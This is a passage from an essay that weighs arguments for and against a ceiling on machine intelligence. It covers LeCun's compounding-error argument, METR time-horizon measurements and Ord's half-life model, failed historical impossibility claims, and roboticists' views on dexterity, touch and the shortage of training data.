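Programs now learn from experience, and language models use words properly most of the time. Whether a machine can enjoy strawberries is a question about feeling, so its performance can't settle it. Turing's warning about generalizing from small samples also applies to optimists, since someone who has watched AI improve for ten years has seen only a small part of what might happen.

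### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a more careful argument against large language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning that each token they produce becomes part of the text from which they produce the next. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, calls e the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

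P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01, the chance that an answer is correct is 37% at 100 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that nobody can fix the problem "without a major redesign".

LeCun (2026) argues for a limit on language models rather than on machines in general. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, he says there is "no question that machines will eventually surpass humans", and advises researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models. He has a stake in this advice because his company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative.

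Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it about how real systems behave: e is the same at every step, errors are independent, and no error can be corrected.

Suppose that errors can be put right. At each step, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. If it starts on track, the chance that it is on track after n steps is

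r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

As n grows, the second part shrinks toward zero, and the chance approaches r/(r + e) instead of zero. The table uses e = 0.01 and an illustrative value of r = 0.1.

| Steps | On track if no error can be repaired | On track if a tenth of errors are repaired at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

A reply in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that models do repair errors. A model that works through a problem in writing may notice that it has reached a wrong answer and correct it. Miranda adds the case of a model with an outside checker, such as Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. If the checker catches every bad step and the model tries again, a 1% error rate adds about ten attempts to a proof of 1,000 steps. But reliable checkers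 exist for only some kinds of work, and no program can check a business plan the way Lean checks a proof.

LeCun could answer that he uses "error" to mean a step from which no correct answer can follow, which makes repair impossible by definition. But then a slip that the model later corrects doesn't count as an error, so e must be lower than the rate of slips, and we can't determine it from how often a model writes something false.

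The argument also works only if e stays above some fixed level. In a thread reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a page of notes in Japanese, LeCun grants that training can make e smaller but says that it cannot eliminate the problem entirely. But suppose the chance of a fatal error is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. It is never zero, yet the chance of getting through any number of steps without a fatal error stays above one half. Real models probably don't follow this pattern, but it shows that a persistent risk of error does not by itself make long answers impossible.

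People make errors too, but they can revise their work. A novelist who chose a fatally wrong word once in a hundred and could never go back would almost certainly spoil the book within a few pages. LeCun's own alternative plans with a world model, which predicts the results of actions. To plan several steps ahead, it applies the model repeatedly to its own predictions, so errors could build up there too unless the robot keeps checking what has actually happened.

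In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and amount of training, to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that making language models as reliable as science requires is "intractable by any reasonable measure". But scaling laws are curves fitted to existing models, so the argument assumes that later models will follow the same curves.

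### Time horizons as a test

If e were stuck at a high value, language models would keep failing at long jobs. The research organisation METR collects evidence on this by paying skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timing them. AI agents, which are models with tools such as the ability to run programs, then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

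METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, which is at least 270 times as long. If we assume that the risk of failure is the same for each minute a task would take a person, that risk fell from about 18% per minute for GPT-4 to about 0.07% for Claude Mythos Preview.

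This refutes the idea that e is fixed at a value high enough to rule out a day's work, but it does not refute LeCun's formula, since he allows that training lowers e. Some of the gain probably comes from models repairing their errors. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read samples of failed attempts and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which often repeated an action that had not worked. METR did not measure e itself, and a minute of human work does not correspond to a fixed number of tokens.

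METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's ability, it needs some tasks that the model cannot do, and there are few of these for the best models. Estimates below 16 hours are also rough. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

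The tasks are also tidier than most work, because each is self-contained and a program can score it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data that Google and OpenAI published about their own use of AI. He finds that models reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. So the rise in METR's horizons is good evidence that error rates can fall a long way, but it doesn't show that a model can be left alone with a day of ordinary office work.

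### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model much like LeCun's, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = (½)^(t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Ord thought that this might explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice and call it two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday and Tuesday.

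The model has only one adjustable number, so it makes definite predictions. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise.

Later results fitted Ord's formula much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Ord's formula predicts 93 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's formula makes them about three times shorter.

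In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton used the Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where λ sets the time scale and k determines how the risk changes. If k is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly near 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37, so human success falls off more slowly on very long tasks.

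| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with constant risk | 80% horizon with k = 0.6 | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 9 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |

A single value of k does not fit both models. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, closer to the human one, which would have explained the large gap between its horizons. Hamilton's estimate put its k near those of the other models, and Ord admits he is puzzled. METR's own horizons also come from a fitted curve. For tasks an agent must complete 99% of the time, that curve and Hamilton's give maximum lengths that differ by a factor of 20. Much useful work needs that level of reliability, and the data do not show which curve is right.

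A falling risk would count against LeCun's argument, but the curves may not show one. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The risk within each task is constant, and the agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, a 72% success rate at one hour would mean a rate of just over a quarter at four hours. The risk seems to fall because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier kind. Real tasks do differ in this way. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

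*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of this sort cannot rule out a constant or even a rising risk within each task, and looks at repeated attempts instead. If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks and the tasks are equally hard, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the others, both attempts will succeed half the time. The agreement between attempts therefore indicates how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and how much of the apparent fall in risk those differences explain.

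Applying this to METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence that the risk falls within a task for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data set, the results pointed to a rising risk, as one would expect if errors compound. These results depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, such as that longer tasks are neither harder nor easier for the agent, relative to their length, than shorter ones. In the newer data set, the signs of rising risk disappear when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. He adds that the difficulty of tasks might grow faster than the time people need for them. So LeCun may be right that errors compound, even though e is not fixed. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

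### Impossibility claims that fell and claims that stand

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances and movements of the stars but never their chemical composition. His claim must have seemed safe, since nobody could fetch a sample. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out how to identify elements from light. Each element absorbs particular colours and leaves dark lines in the spectrum, and Kirchhoff used the lines in sunlight to show that the Sun contains sodium. Astronomers soon did the same for other stars.

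The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in the early 1900s that a practical flying machine could not be built. If you double every dimension of a machine, its wings have four times the area but it weighs eight times as much, so large machines should be too heavy to fly. The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of the speed, and engines were becoming lighter and more powerful. Newcomb restricted his claim to known materials, machinery and forces, much as Landgrebe and Smith refer to any known type of mathematical model. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and by 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour in a machine made of spruce and muslin with a petrol engine.

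The forum post *Overconfident Pessimism* collects similar cases. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the first reactor ran nine years later. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The post suggests that Wright couldn't see a solution and took his ignorance as evidence that flight was extremely hard. This seems plausible for Comte and Newcomb too. But lists of failed predictions prove little about how often pessimists are wrong, because their compilers leave out the pessimists who were right. For example, a reader of the post points out that we still have no economical flying cars.

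We can be confidently pessimistic about perpetual motion. Conservation of energy forbids such a machine whether it uses wheels, magnets or something nobody has thought of, because the law concerns only the energy that goes in and the energy that comes out. Comte and Newcomb, by contrast, had each shown only that the methods they could think of would fail. Turing's proof about the halting problem is as general as the energy law, since it depends on what a perfect checker would have to output, however the checker works.

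Even these claims rest partly on evidence. James Joule and others established conservation of energy in the 1840s through experiments, such as measuring how much a falling weight warms water by turning a paddle in it, and every engine since has been a further test. The halting theorem has been proved, but it is about Turing machines. To apply it to everything engineers could build, we have to assume that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine can. Most physicists and computer scientists accept this assumption, but it is a claim about nature, so logic alone can't establish it.

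These arguments also differ in whether anyone has seen an example of the thing said to be impossible. Nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine, or a person who can settle every halting question. Newcomb could see birds fly, though he could reply that birds are small. Someone who puts the ceiling on machine intelligence below human level is closer to Newcomb's position, because people already do what the machine supposedly cannot. This doesn't prove that engineers will succeed, but the pessimist has to say what brains have that no machine could have.

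In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five predictions in detail, including some by optimists: the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's criticism, Searle's Chinese room, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts, and Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to develop certain drives, such as self-preservation. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. The Dartmouth group had the best credentials in the field but expected far too much from one summer, while Dreyfus, an outsider, saw the difficulties of the 1960s programs more clearly than most insiders. Five famous cases are not a fair sample, but they give no reason to trust confident optimists more than confident pessimists.

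### Where an armchair is enough

Defenders of a ceiling can fairly object that a claim about every possible machine has to rest on reasoning, and that reasoning is sometimes enough. For example, there is a proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Experiments could not have settled this, because a program that answered a million cases correctly might still fail on the next.

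A limit that has been proved needs no experiment to confirm it. But a proof with no premise about people cannot show that machines fall short of people. Logic alone does not show that people can see the truth of a Gödel formula or cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. If a task is impossible because its description contradicts itself, people can't do it either. Argument alone can therefore establish a ceiling that applies to every mind, as the halting theorem probably does, but establishing a ceiling at or below the human level always requires some evidence about humans.

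The claim that machine intelligence has no ceiling also often rests on argument alone. The inference that computers can do what brains do relies on an unproved principle of physics, and no known example supports the further step to machines far more intelligent than us. Some optimists even argue that such machines are inevitable. Fisher and Severini (2025) trace these arguments in *Making AI Inevitable* and conclude that they depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how history and technology develop.

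The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that the Singularity was coming, although nobody could yet predict how. He later added that competition would drive people towards it, since whoever built a superintelligent machine first would gain so much. Competition explains why people would try to build one, but it doesn't show that they could succeed. People also competed for centuries to turn lead into gold by chemistry, which is impossible.

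Kurzweil argues from the history of technology. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but says that one that improves faster then takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns, traces it back to the beginning of the universe, and expects it to bring about the Singularity in the mid-2040s. His argument has the same form as an argument for a ceiling, but the opposite conclusion. It depends on a general law about technologies and on AI being a case of that law. Kurzweil extrapolated the law from examples he chose, and even a perfect record so far would not guarantee that a new technology will always be ready to take over when an old one levels off.

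Fisher and Severini also describe an earlier attempt by the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the 1900s that coal production kept doubling. He extended the pattern to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious. He says present trends would have to continue and superintelligence would have to be feasible, and he considers both likely but neither certain in advance.

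METR's chart cannot settle whether there is a ceiling. METR says an S-shaped curve, which levels off, fits its data poorly because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But it also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve will flatten. Suppose time horizons can never pass 1,600 hours, about 40 weeks of full-time work. When an exponential curve with no ceiling reached 16 hours, an S-curve with the same early growth would be at 15.8. That difference of about ten minutes would be too small to detect with an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6.

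## Have roboticists run into a ceiling?

METR's tasks all take place on a computer, where progress has been fast. Robotics is a harder test, because engineers have been trying to make machines pick things up for more than sixty years and robots are still far worse at it than a child. If something in the nature of machines held them below human level, these engineers might have noticed it. But the best-known sceptics among them mostly blame particular hands, sensors, training methods or shortages of data, and several expect later machines to do better.

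### Moravec's forecast

In a 2008 article for Scientific American, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said he expected that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people with minds rather like a lizard's, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He expected that by 2040 a freely moving machine would have the intellectual abilities of a human being.

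He based this mainly on computing power. Circuits in the retina detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of an image, ten times a second. Moravec knew from his own work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as these circuits, so he scaled up by weight and rounded to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. A home computer in 2008 ran about 10¹⁰ instructions a second, which he compared to a guppy's brain. Closing this 10,000-fold gap takes about 13 doublings, or 20 years if computers double in power every 18 months and 27 years if they double every two years.

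The first part of the forecast failed. In 2010 most robots in people's homes did nothing but vacuum. The rest of Moravec's list is still missing, according to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026. Brooks knows of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around just about any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He says the homes in company videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. He has also seen no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door. Moravec had thought that a guppy's worth of computing would be enough to guide robots reliably through unfamiliar surroundings.

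A forecast can fail just because its date was wrong, so a missed forecast doesn't show that there is a ceiling. Moravec also described what evidence of a ceiling would be. If computing power was not enough, people would eventually find skills that robots lacked even when their computers were as powerful as a whole brain. Scientists could then try to isolate whatever brains have and computers don't. In 2008 he saw "no evidence yet for such a missing principle". Few roboticists have said so directly that they have met no barrier in principle.

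By Moravec's figures, the time for that test may have come. A single AI chip now does about 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second, ten times his estimate for the brain, although these operations are not quite equivalent to the instructions he counted. Robots still cannot clear up after a dinner party in a stranger's house. Someone who believes in a ceiling could argue that this is the result Moravec said would count against him.

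A defender of Moravec might reasonably say it is too early to conclude that roboticists have run into a ceiling, because his test works only if everything else a robot needs already exists. Moravec believed that the body, at least, was ready, and wrote that mechanical arms good enough for manual work already existed and only the artificial brain was lacking. Brooks has found, over much of his career, that robot hands are lacking too.

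### Brooks on hands and touch

The robot arms Brooks began programming at Stanford in 1977 had hands with two parallel fingers that slid together and apart. Forty years later his company was selling a hand with the same basic design. Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, called dexterous manipulation "fiendishly hard". People often asked him what real progress would take, and he answered that if he knew, he would have tried it long ago.

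Brooks makes his fullest argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025. Tesla and Figure, which build humanoid robots, had announced that they would train them largely on video of people doing tasks. Brooks replies that video leaves out most of the information a robot needs to use its hands. It shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether the object has begun to slip.

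He illustrates this with films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. She then tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised and takes about four times as long, failing several times to get a match out of the box, failing to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbling to turn the match the right way round. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, far more than any robot hand has.

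Optimists answer that networks learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write prose once engineers gave them enough data and stopped interfering. Brooks thinks this leaves out how much engineers had prepared the data. Speech systems receive sound that has been cut into short frames and split into frequency bands, with techniques that came partly from telephone engineering. The networks that first did well on pictures look for the same pattern in every part of an image, a design inspired by research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text divided into tokens. Engineers have no such tradition for touch, because nobody has worked out how to record, store and replay it.

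Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. In the usual approach, a robot learns a policy, a rule that maps its current sensor readings directly to its next action. He thinks people often follow a plan instead, and use touch to adjust it as they go.

These are all limits of a method. A better sensor or a better way of recording touch would overcome them, and Brooks praises a group at MIT for trying. In its experiment, a person wears a frame that holds a robot hand parallel to their own and steers the robot's fingers by moving their own. Touch sensors on the robot hand record what happens at each contact. When a reader of the essay proposed other kinds of sensor, Brooks replied that he did not object to them and was only denying that ordinary cameras would be enough.

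Even this narrower claim is open to doubt. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match, so touch makes that task faster and more reliable but is not indispensable. But she had a lifetime of practice with normal fingers, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. Another reader brought up Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's. Most of us can reach into a bag without looking, tell several objects apart and pull out the right one, and factory workers do things like this all day.

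Brooks's own remark from 2018, that a person using a cheap plastic grabber with a trigger and two fingers is more dexterous than any robot hand in history, may be more of a problem for him. The grabber has no touch sensors, although its user feels some force through the handle. Much of what robots lack must therefore be control of the hand, which better learning might improve. Brooks could still be right that video is a poor way to learn it.

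He says language models surprised him too. Nearly everyone had expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could use words well. A reader asked whether dexterity might turn out the same way, with enough video making up for the missing sense, but then objected that nobody has data about hands on the scale of the internet.

### How far away Brooks puts human level

Brooks says that in surveys of experts, his forecasts for human-level AI are usually ten or twenty times further off than those of the next most pessimistic person. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he explains why by comparing AI with flight. In his analogy, the field began with balloons, kites and gliders, and around 2010 machine learning gave it powered aircraft. Aircraft changed the world, but he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which would require someone to invent the rocket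 because even a hundred years of better aircraft would not get us there.

Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is in his analogy. If the Earth had four times its diameter and the same density, chemical rockets might never reach orbit. This is about as close as he comes to allowing for a ceiling, and he presents it as a measure of our ignorance. A reader of the post suggested that the chemistry of life was a better comparison. People once believed that making organic molecules required a vital force, but chemists went on to make more and more complicated ones, with no single leap like the one to the Moon.

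Since 2018, Brooks has published dated forecasts and graded them publicly. The table lists his earliest dates for some of his forecasts about robots, with his comments from 2026.

| Forecast | Not before | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, "I hope!") | Open |
| Robot that gets around almost any US home, in the laboratory | 2026 | No demonstration |
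| The same robot as an affordable product | 2035 | "In real danger" |
| Robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | 2048 | Open |
| Robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | 2050 | Open |

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, hopes for dexterous robot hands by 2040, so he does not think they are impossible. He says the dexterity of robots in real use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" after 2036, but that it may improve markedly before then. He is confident that companies are collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing from it. He also suspects, with less confidence, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

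Brooks thinks his forecasts have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That is a better record than most people in the field have, but he scores the forecasts himself, and a forecast that something will not happen before a certain year comes true whenever progress is slow. He also has a commercial stake, because his company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots on wheels. Investors have asked him why he is building them when humanoids are about to take over.

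### Winfield on bodies and upbringing

Kurzweil predicted that machines would be as smart as people by 2029. In February 2014 Winfield listed his reasons for thinking that robots would not be. Apart from energy costs, which he estimated later, his main point was that engineers have to design a robot's body and software together, and that no existing engineering method is suited to this. He also called for new theories of intelligence and development. In August 2025 Hamed Rajabi, another engineer, made a related complaint in The Conversation that designers of humanoids rely too much on central software.

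Winfield also argued that an adult's intelligence takes many years of development and teaching, so even if someone had secretly built a robot with human potential by 2014, it might not have had time to reach adult intelligence by 2029. He added that no very large research project was working on all these problems together. One candidate, Robot Companions, was shortlisted for ten years of European funding but did not get it.

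A missing theory is a limit of present methods, while a lack of time or money is a practical limit. The argument from childhood looks weaker for machines than for people, because engineers can copy what one robot has learned into a thousand others, which can then pool what they learn. Winfield was confident about a date fifteen years ahead, but he gave no reason to think that robots could never get there.

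### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has quantified the shortage of data. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says he estimated the amount of text on the internet and found that one person would need about 100,000 years to read it. Someone reading 240 words a minute around the clock would read 126 million words a year, or nearly 13 trillion in 100,000 years.

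Robots have no comparable data to learn from. Working out three-dimensional motions from flat video is very hard. Simulation has taught robots to run and do backflips, but Goldberg says it has not worked for useful manual tasks. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot while a computer records the movements, so eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data.

If 10,000 people did this for 2,000 hours a year each, they would need about 44 years to record 100,000 years of movement. But 100,000 robots working around the clock would record it in one year. So the gap is a practical limit, and Goldberg treats it as one. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data on the job. Waymo's cars do this, as do the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. He doesn't expect humanoid surgeons or butlers within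 ten years, but he adds that he is "not saying it's not going to happen".

The figure is very rough, because a year of reading isn't comparable to a year of moving. A ten-year-old can tie her shoes, peel an orange and find a coin in her pocket, so the task can't require 100,000 years of data, even if the present method of learning it does. Perhaps evolution gave her a head start. Moravec used this idea to explain what people now call Moravec's paradox, that much of what is hard for people, such as calculation, is easy for machines, and the other way round. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, but hardly any time to get good at arithmetic.

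Goldberg gave a different explanation on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The next word in a sentence can be any of about 20,000 in common use. A hand with fingers can move in about 20 independent ways, and if each of these had only ten possible settings, the hand would have 10²⁰ possible postures at every moment. A learner would need an enormous number of examples to cover them all.

Moving a finger by a millimetre usually makes little difference, so a learner can apply what it learns from one posture to many others. This makes the number of possible postures a less serious obstacle. Networks learned to label photographs from about a million examples, even though the number of possible photographs is also astronomical. Goldberg calls it a glimmer of hope that networks can compress images so dramatically, but nobody has yet shown that the same works for touch and force.

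Other roboticists think more data is the answer. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate, moderated by Goldberg, on whether that future would be written in code or in data. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, spoke for data. Rus argued that physics provides clean models of controlled settings, but that their assumptions stop holding once a robot goes outside, where it needs experience to adapt. Landgrebe and Smith say much the same about models, but they conclude that machines will fail, while Rus concludes that machines should learn.

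Vanderborght, a roboticist in Brussels, is somewhere in between. He thinks progress will not come from data alone, because robots also need sensors and motors that let them feel and control the force they apply. He expects gradual progress, with no sudden breakthrough like ChatGPT.

### The vote in Hangzhou

In October 2025 Goldberg also moderated a debate about humanoids at IROS, one of the largest robotics conferences, in Hangzhou, China. Robohub's *What's coming up at #IROS2025?* (2025) lists it for 22 October under the title "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers: True or False?" Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* describes what seems to be the same debate, but gives the question as whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. About 3,000 people attended; 80% of them voted no before the debate and 90% did afterwards.

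It matters which question they had in mind, since "soon" might mean five years and 2050 was 25 years away. Neither question is about a ceiling. A person could expect robots to match people at everything by 2045 and still vote no, because robots might cost more than workers or companies might be slow to buy them. Goldberg thinks Andra Keay, who runs the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, moved votes during the debate. She argued that unemployment in the United States had stayed much the same through the arrival of cars, computers and mobile phones, which is a reason to change one's mind about jobs but not about what robots will be able to do.

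The voters may also have been less experienced than "3,000 robotics researchers" suggests. *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration* (Han, Guo and Wang, 2026) reports that 8,004 people registered for the conference and 55.77% of them were students. When the interviewer asked Goldberg whether the voters might share a blind spot, he said no, because they worked with robots and knew the robots' limitations. That experience is a good reason to trust them about the robots of 2025, but a much weaker reason to trust them about those of 2050.

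All About Industries reports that experts at another large conference, ICRA in Vienna in June 2026, thought the AI in humanoids still needed a lot of training before it would be fit for factories. They still expected humanoids to enter the workforce in the medium term.

### What robots can do so far

Goldberg told Fortune (2015) that most robots with mechanical limbs had the dexterity of a two-year-old child. Ten years later he said no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb, and in the Nautilus interview he said humanoids still couldn't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables.

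When people say robots "can't" do something, they may mean never or not reliably. In 2024 Google DeepMind showed a pair of robot arms tying a shoelace. A roboticist could fairly answer that this was one prepared task, and that a robot that can tie one shoe on a laboratory table may fail with a different shoe on somebody's foot.

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust AI, proposed a more useful standard in 2025. He listed fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do and called them an Olympics for humanoids. In one, the robot has to hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

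Holson also explained why so many robot videos show towels being folded. Engineers typically steer a robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds, repeat this hundreds of times, and train a network to imitate the recordings. The person steering gets little sense of force and can do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them. Holson guessed from the videos that the trained robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres. A robot can fold a towel despite these limits, but fastening a shirt button takes more precision, touch and finger control.

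In December 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains software for many kinds of robot, published its attempts at some of Holson's tasks. After extra training on each task, its robots went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy frying pan. They had simple two-fingered grippers and relied mainly on cameras. The robots often failed, and the company ran the trials itself. If outside testers got similar results, Brooks would have been too pessimistic about how much a robot can do without a good sense of touch, though he might still be right about reaching into a bag.

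Viewers can easily miss how much people help in such demonstrations. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that companies showed videos of humanoids working alone, but that in all the live demonstrations of manipulation a person was steering them. The plans for putting humanoids in customers' homes all involved a remote operator too. Comparing how a robot performs with and without an operator helps show what limits it. If it succeeds only with a person at the controls, its body is good enough for the task and the fault is in its software. If it fails even with a skilled operator, the problem is probably in its hands, its sensors or its link to the operator.

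Driving is the physical skill with the longest public record. In 1995 an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States, mostly on highways, and drove itself more than 95% of the time. In 2005 several cars finished a 132-mile desert course without drivers, and two years later several drove for half a day in city traffic. Waymo's driverless taxis came later and still need people. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo says that its cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

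Brooks would reasonably object that this is not self-driving in the original sense, but each stage of this history removed a limitation that had looked serious at the stage before. Robotic hands have no comparable record of progress. Allwork.Space reports that robots in China have begun to replace workers in niches such as hotel food deliveries and some assembly lines, but that industry has not adopted them on a large scale beyond limited pilot projects.

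### What "we have found no ceiling" is worth

Even if every roboticist agreed with Moravec that no barrier in principle had turned up, their agreement would not be evidence against a ceiling at human level. If you have never driven a car faster than 30 miles an hour, you don't know whether it can do 120. Robots handle objects far less well than people do, so they could not yet have reached such a ceiling, and their makers would report the same thing whether or not one existed.

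A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the height of the ceiling. Start with even odds that there is one. Let s be the probability that, if it exists, roboticists would have seen signs of it by now, and assume for simplicity that they would see no such signs if it didn't exist. When they report no signs, the probability of a ceiling falls from one half to

(1 − s)/(2 − s).

For a ceiling at human level, s might be 0.1, because progress could slow before machines got there, and the probability then falls only to 47%. For a ceiling at the level of a simple insect, which robots would very probably have reached, s might be 0.9, and the probability falls to 9%. These values of s are invented, but any reasonable choice gives the same pattern. Roboticists' experience is therefore good evidence against very low ceilings but almost no evidence against one at human level.

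The answer also depends on the skill. Goldberg mentions that robots can now run a half marathon faster than a human, so there is no ceiling at human level on running along a road. Whether there is one on finding a coin in a pocket is still an open question.

Robots had two-fingered grippers in 1977 and still had them in 2017, but this apparent stall is only weak evidence of a ceiling. We would expect the same stall from poor sensors, too little data and small budgets.

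Engineers would have trouble telling whether they had hit a limit in principle, because in the workshop it would look like any other unsolved problem. When a wheel slowed down, people who built perpetual motion machines blamed the friction in that particular bearing and set out to make a better one. They were right about the friction each time, but it took a general law about energy to show that no bearing would ever be good enough.

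Brooks may be in the same position when he blames the lack of touch, or he may be right. People will know more when somebody builds a hand with a good sense of touch. If it can find the keys in a coat pocket, touch was the problem. Otherwise, engineers will look for the next missing part, without a law like the conservation of energy that they could use to work out whether to stop.

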